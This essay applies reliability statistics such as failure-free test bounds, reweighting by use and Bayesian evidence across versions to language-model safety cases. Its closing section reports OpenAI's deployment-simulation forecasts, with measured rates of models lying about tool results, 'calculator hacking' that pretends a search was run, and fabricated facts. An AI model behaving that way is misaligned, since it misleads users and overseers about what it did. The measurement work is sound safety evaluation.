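Reweighting is harder when the tests produced no failures, because the class rates are unknown. One could calculate an upper bound of 3/nᵢ for each class, where nᵢ is the number of tests in it, and average the bounds, weighted by each class's share of use. This is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every class is at its upper bound at once. With five classes, that means about three expected failures in each, or 15 in total, and a system that bad would have only about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing every test.

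Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, treat the classes jointly. Their setting is a nuclear protection system, whose classes are the kinds of plant incident that it must respond to. If the tests are independent, the probability that every one of them passes is

(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − qₘ)^nₘ

As with the rule of three, the tester keeps every combination of class rates for which this probability is at least α, and looks for the combination with the highest overall failure rate. To make the search easier, Bishop and Povyakalo replace each (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ with e^(−nᵢqᵢ), which is never smaller. This lets in a few extra combinations, so the answer can only err on the side of caution. Taking logarithms then gives a simple condition:

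n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/α)

The left side is the expected number of failures in the tests. At 95 per cent confidence the right side is 3.0, so a test record with no failures is compatible with up to about three expected failures, however they are spread over the classes.

The worst case depends on where those three expected failures would do the most damage in use. Each one that the tester attributes to class i raises that class's failure probability by 1/nᵢ, and so raises the overall rate by pᵢ/nᵢ. The overall rate is therefore highest when all three belong to the class with the largest pᵢ/nᵢ, because moving any of them elsewhere would lower the total. This gives the bound:

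Q ≤ (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

The formula therefore places all the possible failures in the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. Failures may not be concentrated there, but a test record with no failures can't rule it out. If each class's share of the tests equals its share of use, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class and the formula reduces to the usual 3/N.

A failure probability can't exceed 1, so the formula is a close approximation only if the worst class has had at least three tests, or five at 99 per cent confidence. With fewer, the tester has to assume that the class always fails and assign the rest of the three expected failures to the class with the next-highest ratio.

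### Six tests out of three thousand

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. While use matches the tests, the 95 per cent bound is 1 in 1,000. Then class 3 grows from 0.2 to 10.2 per cent of use, at the expense of class 5:

| Class | Clean tests | Old share of use | New share of use | 3.0 × new share ÷ tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1.0 in 1,000 |
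| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 50.9 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 in 1,000 |

The new bound is the largest figure in the last column, about 51 times the old one. The approximation is rather loose because class 3 has only six tests, and an exact calculation gives 40.1 in 1,000. That is still a fortyfold increase, even though the system has not changed and has never failed a test. Six passed tests can only rule out failure rates above 39 per cent for class 3. Class 3 makes up a tenth of all use, so its failures could occur in about 4 per cent of all use.

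Bishop and Povyakalo also express the loss as a number of relevant tests. A test set that matched the new mix and included all six class 3 tests could have only 59 tests in total, so the other 2,941 no longer help. Engineers had earlier suggested discarding tests that don't fit a new profile, and this derivation gives a formal reason to do so.

An older formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger gives about 6 in 1,000 for the same example. It effectively divides the three expected failures among the classes in proportion to their use, but a record with no failures doesn't justify that division.

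The tester can protect the bound by adding tests to the class that might grow. For each percentage point by which the class's share might rise, the tester adds 1 per cent of the original number of tests. A 10-point rise therefore requires 10 per cent of 3,000, or 300 more tests. With 306 clean tests in class 3, the bound stays at 1 in 1,000 even if that class grows to 10.2 per cent. But class 1 is now the weak point, and a 10-point rise there would push the bound to about 2.3 in 1,000. If the tester doesn't know which class will grow, adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, preserves the original bound even if any of the classes grow by up to 10 points.

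Protecting against small errors in the estimated shares of rare classes takes few extra tests. In another of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, a tester who needs 4,600 tests also wants at least five in each of 50 very rare classes, which adds no more than 250. By their formula, however, five tests protect the bound only while a class makes up less than about 0.1 per cent of use. A developer who knows nothing about the future mix needs as many tests in each class as the whole system would otherwise need. With five classes and a target of 1 in 1,000, that means about 15,000 tests instead of 3,000.

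### Languages, user groups and conversation lengths

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. In the following hypothetical example, a developer has 30,000 independent, failure-free test conversations, mostly short ones in English with adults, and plans to launch the chatbot in Brazilian schools as well. The table shows the bound when the developer divides the conversations in different ways:

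| Division | Class that sets the bound | Clean tests of it | Planned share of use | Bound on overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All conversations | 30,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Language | Portuguese | 600 | 30% | 1 in 670 |
| User group | Under-18s | 300 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Length | More than 20 turns | 30 | 2% | 1 in 500 |

Long conversations weaken the bound most, although they are the smallest class. They also need the fewest extra tests to fix. Under the division by length, another 570 tests of long conversations without a failure would restore the bound to 1 in 10,000, while the division by language would need another 8,400 in Portuguese.

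Long conversations are worth treating separately. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade over long ones. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violated its safeguards. OpenAI has since reported large improvements, most recently in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A record of only short conversations would not have shown the problem or the improvement.

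Some of the most important classes are very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A representative test set of 30,000 messages would include about 15 of these. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially. If the true share were 0.15 per cent, the bound on failures from this class would triple from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,300. Another 30 tests of the class without a failure would bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

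Even then, a low overall bound is weak evidence of how the model treats those users. Fifteen clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 18 per cent in the class. The overall bound does not rule out that rate either, because 18 per cent of 0.05 per cent is below 1 in 10,000. If failures in that class are especially harmful, the safety case needs a separate claim about it, with enough tests to support the claim.

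### Shares that are hard to know

To use the formula, a developer has to know the new shares, and so must sort real traffic into the same classes as the tests. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested models that read hazard statements from the European Chemicals Agency's web pages. They divided the substances into those with one statement and those with several. None of the three models failed on substances with one statement, while the weakest failed in 30 of 70 runs on the others. But finding the number of statements is part of the model's task, so a developer can't use that number to sort incoming requests. Tunctürk and colleagues note that sorting a log of real use would require something visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. Conversation length has a similar problem, because nobody knows it until the conversation ends.

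When a log is short, they recommend giving each class's share of demands as an interval. If mₖ of M logged demands belong to a class, its expected share lies between mₖ/(M + s) and (mₖ + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior opinion. If 2 of 1,000 logged demands belong to the class and s = 2, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. This interval reflects only uncertainty about the prior, so a safety case would need a further margin for sampling error and for changes in use after the log ends.

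The mix of uses can change a lot. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35 per cent of chats on weekdays to almost 50 per cent at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If tax questions are a class and no other class grew by a larger factor, a record with no failures that matches use in May gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is eight times as high for April 14 as for May. The bound for the whole year would rise much less, because the surge was brief.

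### Changes inside a class, and new classes

The formula also assumes that each class keeps the same failure rate when its share changes, but each class contains different kinds of conversation, which may fail at different rates. Suppose one kind of Portuguese conversation fails once in 1,000 times and the rest never fail. If that kind grows from a tenth of the class to half, the class's failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, even though the overall share of Portuguese conversations and the reweighted estimate stay the same.

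Anthropic's usage data suggest that this happens even in narrow classes. In the March report, people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, and a gap of 3 to 4 percentage points remained when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. Experience may not be the cause, since Claude judged whether the conversations succeeded, and people who find it useful are more likely to stay. But the cause hardly matters for reweighting, because the success rate within each task may fall if many new users arrive, even though the mix of tasks stays the same.

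Wording can also affect the failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment in which an older model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning. Zhao therefore recommends estimating both how often real users make a given request and how often they phrase it in each way. A test set with only one cleanly worded version of each request omits this variation.

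When conversations are classed by one feature, such as length, each class can still change in another, such as topic. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), tutoring conversations averaged 3.1 turns, compared with 1.4 for translation. If more students arrive, long conversations will become more common, and a larger share of them will be about schoolwork. Reweighting by length corrects only for the increase in long conversations.

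If the tests left out a class of use altogether, the tester can't exclude the possibility that it always fails, so the overall bound on the failure rate can't be lower than that class's share of use. If 5 per cent of use is of a kind that nobody tested, the best available bound is 1 in 20, however good the results for the other 95 per cent. As Zhao says, weighting can't replace observations from excluded regions. Labelling a class "other" and testing a few examples doesn't help much either, since next year's "other" demands may have nothing in common with this year's. According to Anthropic's June report, most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long-running tasks that the model carries out as an agent. A list of classes drawn up for the conversations would have left out the agent's tasks.

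Sometimes a single conversation is too short to be the unit. OpenAI describes risks that emerge across separate conversations, where one contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks harmless by itself. No classification of single conversations, however fine, will capture these risks. The developer would have to define a demand as something longer, such as one user's activity over a week.

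### How finely to divide the demands

Many of these problems seem to require more and smaller classes, which make it more plausible that the demands within each class are exchangeable but leave fewer tests in each. In Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, splitting a class can never lower the bound. The ratio for a combined class, (p₁ + p₂)/(n₁ + n₂), always lies between p₁/n₁ and p₂/n₂, so at least one of the parts has a ratio at least as high as the whole. A developer can therefore always get the lowest bound by using a single class, so the size of the bound doesn't show whether the division is right.

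A class is worth splitting when there is reason to expect both that its parts fail at different rates and that their proportions will change. Suppose a class has two parts with failure rates q₁ and q₂, and the first part's share of the class grows by δ. The class rate changes by δ(q₁ − q₂), which is close to zero if the two parts fail about equally often or if their proportions stay about the same. Days of the week probably don't need their own classes once the developer has separated personal use from work, but long conversations do if a launch is likely to bring more of them.

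Engineers who test self-driving cars face the same choice. Many now prefer to test selected situations, such as a car cutting in ahead, rather than drive long distances and wait for them to occur. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) write the overall failure probability as the same weighted sum used above, with types of scenario as the classes. But speed, distance and rainfall vary continuously, so any boundary between classes is partly arbitrary. A boundary at 50 kilometres an hour, for example, separates 49 from 51 but groups 51 with 69. The number of combinations also grows quickly, as it did with the parts of a language model deployment. Ten such quantities with five bands each would make almost 10 million classes.

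Zhao and colleagues stress that covering every class is not enough to estimate the remaining risk. The tester also needs to know how often each class occurs on the road and how often the car fails in it. These frequencies change, for example when a city builds new roads or starts roadworks.

They also show that giving every class the same number of tests is not always the better way to find faults. Suppose there are 100 classes and 10,000 tests, and a fault causes 1 failure in every 100 demands in one class. Equal testing puts 100 tests in that class and has a 63 per cent chance of exposing the fault. If the class makes up only 0.1 per cent of use, testing in proportion to use would put about 10 tests there and have a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. But if the class makes up 20 per cent of use, proportional testing would put 2,000 tests there and almost certainly expose the fault, which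 would also cause failures 200 times as often in use. Bishop and Povyakalo's strategy of testing in proportion to use, with a minimum number of tests for each rare class, combines some of the advantages of both.

For language models, Zhao proposes judging a set of classes by whether it helps to predict outcomes in later use. A developer could divide last month's conversations into classes, once by language and once by length, reweight each set of class failure rates to this month's mix, and see which prediction is closer to this month's failure rate. This comparison is feasible for common, minor failures, but severe failures would be too rare. The developer would then have to argue that the rates of severe failures differ between the same classes as the rates of minor ones.

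## Carrying evidence from an earlier version to a new one

Reweighting assumes that the system has stayed the same. When a developer releases a new version, the old failure rates may not apply, even if the users and prompts match perfectly. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when plant operators wanted to install devices that had worked well elsewhere for years but had not been developed to modern safety rules.

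### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It lets engineers use a record of past operation, known as "proven in use" evidence, instead of meeting some of its design requirements. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the record must come from an identical system used under identical conditions.

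The published wording is slightly less strict. Guidance from the Commission, reproduced in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, requires past conditions to be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones. If they differ at all, engineers must show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are unlikely enough. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) asks for evidence that the application is "clearly comparable", and for records of hours in use and firmware revisions. IEC's supplement on reused software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), covers such claims only at the lowest two of the standard's four safety levels.

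Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, argues that "sufficiently similar" use, the phrase in the standard's 2010 software rules, is too lax. Ladkin imagines a supplier whose temperature sensor has run for half a million hours without failure. When one of the sensor's chips is discontinued, the supplier substitutes a newer chip that executes the old instructions in exactly the same way, and leaves the main software unchanged. But the new chip raises more error signals in extreme heat, which the next customer's plant reaches every day and the earlier plants reached only in emergencies. The software crashes after repeated bursts of four simultaneous errors. It never crashed in the earlier plants because operators shut them down after each emergency, and the software restarted. In the new plant, the sensor fails about once a fortnight, roughly 300 times as often as its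 safety level allows.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, maintain that engineers can use the standard formulas only if the old and new inputs have identical distributions. They describe software that stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's logs don't include that combination. If it occurs occasionally in the new use, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new uses match in every other respect.

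Salako and colleagues accept that a small change can sharply reduce reliability, but they point out that this is rare. A record from a slightly different system is no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict, but it is still relevant evidence, and they call a rule that discards it "too Draconian". Discarding the record matters most when the required failure rate is so low that nobody could test the new version for long enough. It is hard to say how much weaker the old record is as evidence after the change.

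### Two failure rates and one claim

Let a be the old version's failure probability and b the new version's. Hardly anyone could justify a full joint prior for a and b, so Salako and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use two main beliefs in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The first is that, with probability θ, the old version's failure probability, a, is at most ε. This engineering goal is well below the target p that the assessor wants to demonstrate. The second is that, with probability φ, the new version's failure probability, b, is no higher than the old version's (b ≤ a). Zhao and colleagues call φ the confidence in improvement, although it also covers the case where the two failure probabilities are equal.

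Suppose the old version then passes n_A demands without a failure and the new one passes n_B. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each pair (a, b) by the probability of seeing both records given that pair, (1 − a)^n_A × (1 − b)^n_B. The confidence that the new version meets its target is the sum of these products over pairs with b ≤ p, divided by their sum over all pairs.

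To find the worst prior, imagine an opponent who has to respect the two beliefs but may otherwise spread the probability in whatever way most harms the case for the new version. If φ + θ is more than 1, the opponent uses three pairs:

| Prior probability | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| φ + θ − 1 | Only just meets the goal (ε) | The same (ε) |
| 1 − θ | Only just misses the target (p) | The same (p) |
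| 1 − φ | Almost perfect | Only just misses the target (p) |

The opponent can't avoid the first row, because the two beliefs overlap by at least φ + θ − 1. Everything else can go to a new version that misses its target. It misses by as little as possible, since a terrible version would soon fail a test and give itself away. In the last row the old version is almost perfect, so that even a very long clean record does nothing to rule that row out. The assessor's confidence in the target is then

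(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B) / [(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B) + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n_B]

The final term does not contain n_A, so if nobody has run the new version and n_B is zero, that term stays at 1 − φ however long the old record is. The confidence then cannot exceed 1 − (1 − φ)/θ, which is slightly below φ. The confidence is limited because, even if the assessor knew the old version's failure rate exactly, there would still be a chance of 1 − φ that the new version was worse, and neither belief limits how much worse. Only runs of the new version, or separate evidence about it, can raise the guaranteed confidence above φ.

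If φ is 1, the final term disappears and the two records are added together. Complete pooling is therefore safe for an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse, even if the two rates differ.

The developer in the opening example had 54,000 clean sessions on older versions. Leave tools aside, and suppose that those sessions came from a single old version, with the same mix of use as the new one. The developer wants 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and is 90 per cent confident that the old version met a goal of 1 in a million. The formula gives:

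| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Confidence in the target from old sessions alone | Clean sessions of the new version needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 0 |
| 95% | 94.1% | 1,760 |
| 90% | 88.3% | 9,330 |
| 80% | 76.8% | 17,700 |

The current version's 6,000 failure-free sessions are more than enough if φ is 95 per cent, but too few if it is 90 per cent. The developer's confidence in the update matters more here than another 50,000 sessions from the earlier version would.

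The last two rows seem paradoxical, because an assessor who ignored the old version but was 90 per cent confident that the new one met the goal would need fewer clean sessions, about 7,550. Zhao and colleagues found the same thing with self-driving cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers, a company with 90 per cent confidence in its engineering goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality. If it then updates the car, it needs about 19 million more when φ is 99 per cent, but 170 million more when φ is 80 per cent. The requirements differ because one assessor has strong reasons to trust the new version directly, while the other knows only that it is probably no worse than something trustworthy.

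### When the old record adds little

Salako and colleagues also consider an assessor who has both kinds of reason. In one of their examples, a company has driven a car in one city and wants to use it in a second. The target is at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles. The company is 90 per cent confident that the car meets a goal 100 times stricter in each city. If it is also 95 per cent confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, their formula gives these requirements for 95 per cent confidence in the target:

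| Fatality-free miles in the first city | Fatality-free miles needed in the second |
|---|---|
| Left out of the assessment | 75 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The old record helps a great deal in the middle of the table and hurts at both ends. The rise after a single mile comes from the worst prior, which places some of the probability that the car is safe in the second city on cases where it is hopeless in the first. One clean mile in the first city eliminates those cases, along with the probability placed on them.

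The rise at the bottom has a different cause. A car that only just meets the goal would have, on average, one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, so a record that long starts to favour the pair in which the car is almost perfect in the first city and slightly inadequate in the second. Salako and colleagues point out that the assessor has said nothing to exclude this belief, though they expect readers to object that experience would not support it. An assessor who can justify a further belief should add it, for example that the new version is equally likely to be an improvement however good the old one was. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the assessor specifies the prior in more detail.

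If φ falls to 80 per cent in the two-city example, the company needs about 87 million miles in the second city, however good its record in the first. This is because the company is already 90 per cent confident in the second city on other grounds, and being 80 per cent confident in the comparison between the cities can't raise that.

A short record for the old version adds little even when φ is high. In another of the paper's examples, the old version of reactor protection software has handled 100 demands without failure, and the target for the new one is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that each version meets a goal of 1 in a million, and the new version passes 10,000 tests. Raising φ from 80 to 99 per cent then increases confidence that the new version meets the target only from 95.6 to 96.0 per cent. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands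 would probably handle 100 without failure, as would one that fails once in a million, so it hardly matters how closely the new version resembles the old.

### Grounds for claiming improvement

Because so much depends on φ, it needs its own evidence. Salako and colleagues describe several possible grounds for it, and four matter most here.

The new version may come from a better process, with less error-prone methods or more thorough checking. This is evidence about what the two processes usually produce, but the new version could still be worse than the old one if it turned out unusually badly or the old one unusually well.

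If engineers made the new version by fixing known defects in the old one, it should avoid some of the old failures, but fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues would limit φ by how often fixes to comparable systems have reduced reliability. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests 50 per cent as a cautious value for φ when an assessor knows only that programmers succeed more often than they do harm. By the formula above, that value would make the old version's record almost useless.

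The argument for carrying evidence over to a new version is much stronger when the only change is an added safeguard. If the safeguard is an independent monitor that can only trigger the safe action, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed. Its failure probability therefore can't be higher than the old system's, whatever that was. Some doubt remains, because safety devices have occasionally made systems less safe.

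The fourth ground applies when the setting changes. Suppose engineers test a system with a higher proportion of difficult demands than it will meet in use, and keep the mix within each class of demand the same. The system then fails at the same rate on each class in use as in testing, but it meets the difficult classes less often, so its overall failure rate in use is no higher than in testing. The engineers must know which classes are difficult for this system. If they only know which classes have usually been difficult for similar software, the expected failure rate is still no higher in use than in testing, but this system's actual rate may be.

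Beliefs about a new setting can be badly wrong. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding. The first version of Ariane 5's control system was effectively certain to destroy the rocket.

Even certainty that a new version is no worse than the old one does not justify treating it as a copy. Littlewood and colleagues show that using the distribution of the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new version is optimistic. In one of their examples, the old version's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 and the new version passes 100,000 tests. Reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 112,000, but the worst case consistent with "no worse" is 1 in 38,000, because the new version may have improved just enough to pass.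 Tests without failures quickly rule out a version that fails once in 100 demands, but not one that has improved from that rate to once in 30,000.

### Counting old sessions at a discount

A simpler way to use an old record is to count each session as a fraction of a session. Statisticians do this with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1. The likelihood of n failure-free sessions, (1 − q)^n, becomes (1 − q)^(wn), as if there had been only wn sessions. With w = 0.1, 100,000 failure-free sessions count as 10,000, and the 95 per cent upper bound on q rises from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 3,300.

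This is easy to calculate and explain, but it represents a different kind of doubt from φ. Suppose an engineer sees a 5 per cent chance that an update broke something badly enough to make one session in 100 fail. With a uniform prior and a weight of 0.1, the 100,000 old sessions reduce the probability of a failure rate that high to below 10⁻⁴⁰. The discount shrinks the sample but still treats every remaining session as a session of the new version. A long enough old record can therefore push the bound as low as the developer likes, whereas under conservative Bayesian inference φ limits the confidence.

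The weight needs a justification too, and the best source is the history of earlier updates. Suppose a milder failure occurs at a rate of about q, and its rate typically changes by τ from one version to the next, after allowing for sampling error. An estimate of the new rate from n old sessions then has two sources of error, with a combined variance of about q/n + τ². A sample of m sessions of the new version would have a variance of q/m. Setting these equal shows how many new sessions the old record is worth:

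m = n / (1 + nτ²/q)

If the failure rate, q, is 1 per cent and typically changes by τ = 0.3 percentage points between versions, 10,000 old sessions are worth 1,000 new ones, a weight of 0.1. But 100,000 old sessions are worth only about 1,100, a weight of 0.011. Their value can never exceed q/τ², or 1,111 sessions, because testing the old version more doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much the new one has changed. A developer who calculated the weight from a small record and applied it to a large one would badly overstate the evidence.

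The developer can't estimate how much weight to give old sessions from clean records alone. After 100,000 clean old sessions, a weight of 0.1 gives a 97 per cent chance that the next 300 sessions are also clean, and a weight of 1 gives 99.7 per cent, so seeing 300 clean sessions hardly favours either weight. The developer has to estimate the weight from common failures and then argue that the rates of rare, severe failures are about as stable from version to version, which is far from obvious for a retrained model.

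### Using early operation to justify more

A developer who can't yet support a claim about the failure rate may be able to support the more modest claim that nothing will go wrong in the next period of use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) analyse the common practice of starting with limited use and expanding it as long as there are no accidents.

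In the simplest version, the assessor begins with a probability P that the system has no relevant faults at all. Suppose it completes T demands without a mishap. The worst prior puts the remaining 1 − P on a single failure probability q, so the chance of completing another kT demands is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^((1 + k)T)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

The method uses the q that makes the chance of no mishap in the next stretch smallest. If q were high, the system would probably have failed already, and if it were very low, the system would probably survive the next stretch too, so the worst value is in between. The resulting minimum depends only on P and on k, the length of the next stretch relative to the last. For a 95 per cent chance of no mishap, the next stretch can be five times as long as the last if P starts at 92 per cent, the same length if it starts at 82 per cent, and a fifth as long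 if it starts at 50 per cent.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster because there are more cars on the road. If a company adds cars at a steady rate, one year without a mishap supports about another year and a half of operation instead of five. If it doubles production after five years, it can look ahead 5.8 years instead of 7.2. A single mishap invalidates the argument because it proves that the system was not free of faults.

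Language models have faults, so a developer would need the paper's weaker version, in which P is the probability that the failure rate is too low to matter over the period. This severely limits the argument for a popular product, and it suits a small pilot better than a general release. A failure rate of 1 in a million sessions adds a risk of about 1 per cent over 10,000 sessions, but a service with a million sessions a day reaches that number in about a quarter of an hour.

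Updates interrupt this process because the calculation assumes a constant failure probability. Bishop and colleagues say that developers may keep counting the earlier operation if they can show that the update did not reduce safety. If they are only fairly confident of this, φ limits what the earlier operation can support. Otherwise, the new version needs its own value of P and starts again with T at zero. Suppose traffic is steady and the developer updates the model every week. With P at 92 per cent, little more than a day of failure-free use covers the rest of the week. With P at 50 per cent, six failure-free days cover about the next 29 hours, by which time the next update has arrived.

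### What holds for a retrained language model

The grounds for claiming improvement come from systems whose engineers can usually tell what a change affects. Retraining a language model adjusts weights that the model uses for many kinds of task, so fixing one behaviour can alter others. OpenAI measured such changes between versions in the GPT-5 series and found that some unwanted behaviours became rarer and others more common. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine learning systems may make the failure probability go up and down without reducing it overall.

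A fix can eliminate the failure it targets and still raise the total failure rate. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 10 of every 100,000 sessions and leaks private data in 1. Retraining eliminates the bad advice but raises leaks to 15. Total failures rise from 11 to 15, yet a developer who tested only the medical advice would report an improvement. The second ground therefore supports a high φ only for the behaviour the developer set out to fix, and only if the new tests go beyond the examples used in training.

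A better process is weak evidence for similar reasons. New versions often have better safety training, but they also gain abilities and tools that create new ways to fail. The track record of earlier updates would be more persuasive, but it is usually short. If a developer has made n updates, none of which raised the failure rate, and judges the updates exchangeable, the uniform prior described earlier gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next one will raise it. A φ of 95 per cent then requires 18 harmless updates in a row, and 99 per cent requires 98. For rare failures, the developer usually can't tell whether an update was harmless, because neither version has any recorded failures.

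An update's size is a poor guide to whether it belongs in that track record. The instruction that Anthropic added to make Claude Code less wordy was a tiny change compared with retraining, but it still damaged coding quality. φ should depend on how a change could cause the failure in question, not on whether a law or a company counts the result as a new model.

Harsher testing remains useful when the weights stay the same and only the users change. If long conversations made up a larger share of a developer's tests than they do of real use, the developer can claim that the overall failure rate in use is no higher than in the tests, provided that long conversations do fail more often and that the tested ones resemble the real ones. Retraining undermines this argument because it can change the failure rate within each class of conversation, and even which classes are difficult.

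Evidence carries over best when the change is an added safeguard. If the developer keeps the model and its instructions the same and adds a filter that can only block outputs, the new system should fail only on occasions when the old one would have failed. This assumes that blocking an output is not itself a failure, which is reasonable when a user requests weapon designs, but less so when someone needs urgent medical help or when the filter stops an agent halfway through moving a customer's files. Users may also rephrase a blocked request until something gets through, so the developer should count the whole conversation as the demand and check what happens after a block.

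The argument fails if the developer retrains the model at the same time. Even an unchanged filter cannot keep its good record, because its inputs are the model's outputs, and a new model may word the same harmful content in ways the filter has never processed. Similarly, the unchanged software in Ladkin's temperature sensor failed after the chips around it began to send it different signals. The developer has to run the filter on the new model's outputs to find out whether it still works.

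## Replaying old conversations through a new model

Before releasing a new model, a developer can give it conversations that real users had with the previous version and see how it answers. Only the users' requests come from the old conversations, so any failures are the new model's. OpenAI tried this on its GPT-5 series, compared the forecast failure rates with those observed after release, and published the results in June 2026. This comparison directly tests what carries over from one version to the next.

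### How the forecast works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method deployment simulation. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers set a fixed grading prompt for each kind of failure they want to track. GPT-5 Thinking labels every reply using these prompts, and the share it flags is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

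Let r(X → Y) be the failure rate when model X answers prefixes from conversations with model Y, and let r(X) be X's failure rate in real use. The forecast of r(5.4) was r(5.4 → 5.2), because GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2. Unlike reweighting by operational profile, which applies the old failure rates to a new mix of demands, deployment simulation measures the failure rates again on the old mix. Deployment simulation therefore assumes that the old and new prefixes are exchangeable, but not that the two models are.

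The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by employees, in the enterprise product, in the coding agent Codex, or through the API, which other companies use to build on the models. A safety case for business customers would therefore need a separate argument that those customers resemble the users in the study.

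For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine cover behaviour such as inventing the results of a tool. One of these nine, reasoning that mentions being in a test, is not strictly a failure. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Was it better than assuming no change?

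The cheapest forecast is that the new version will fail exactly as often as the old one did. Williams and colleagues call this the previous-rate baseline. It costs nothing, and any more elaborate method ought to beat it. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
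| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first and last rows show the method at its best and worst. Lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing their results, more than tripled between the versions, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, also more than tripled, but the simulation predicted a large fall and was wrong by a factor of 21. Used as a prediction, the old version's rate was wrong by a factor of 3.2 in both cases.

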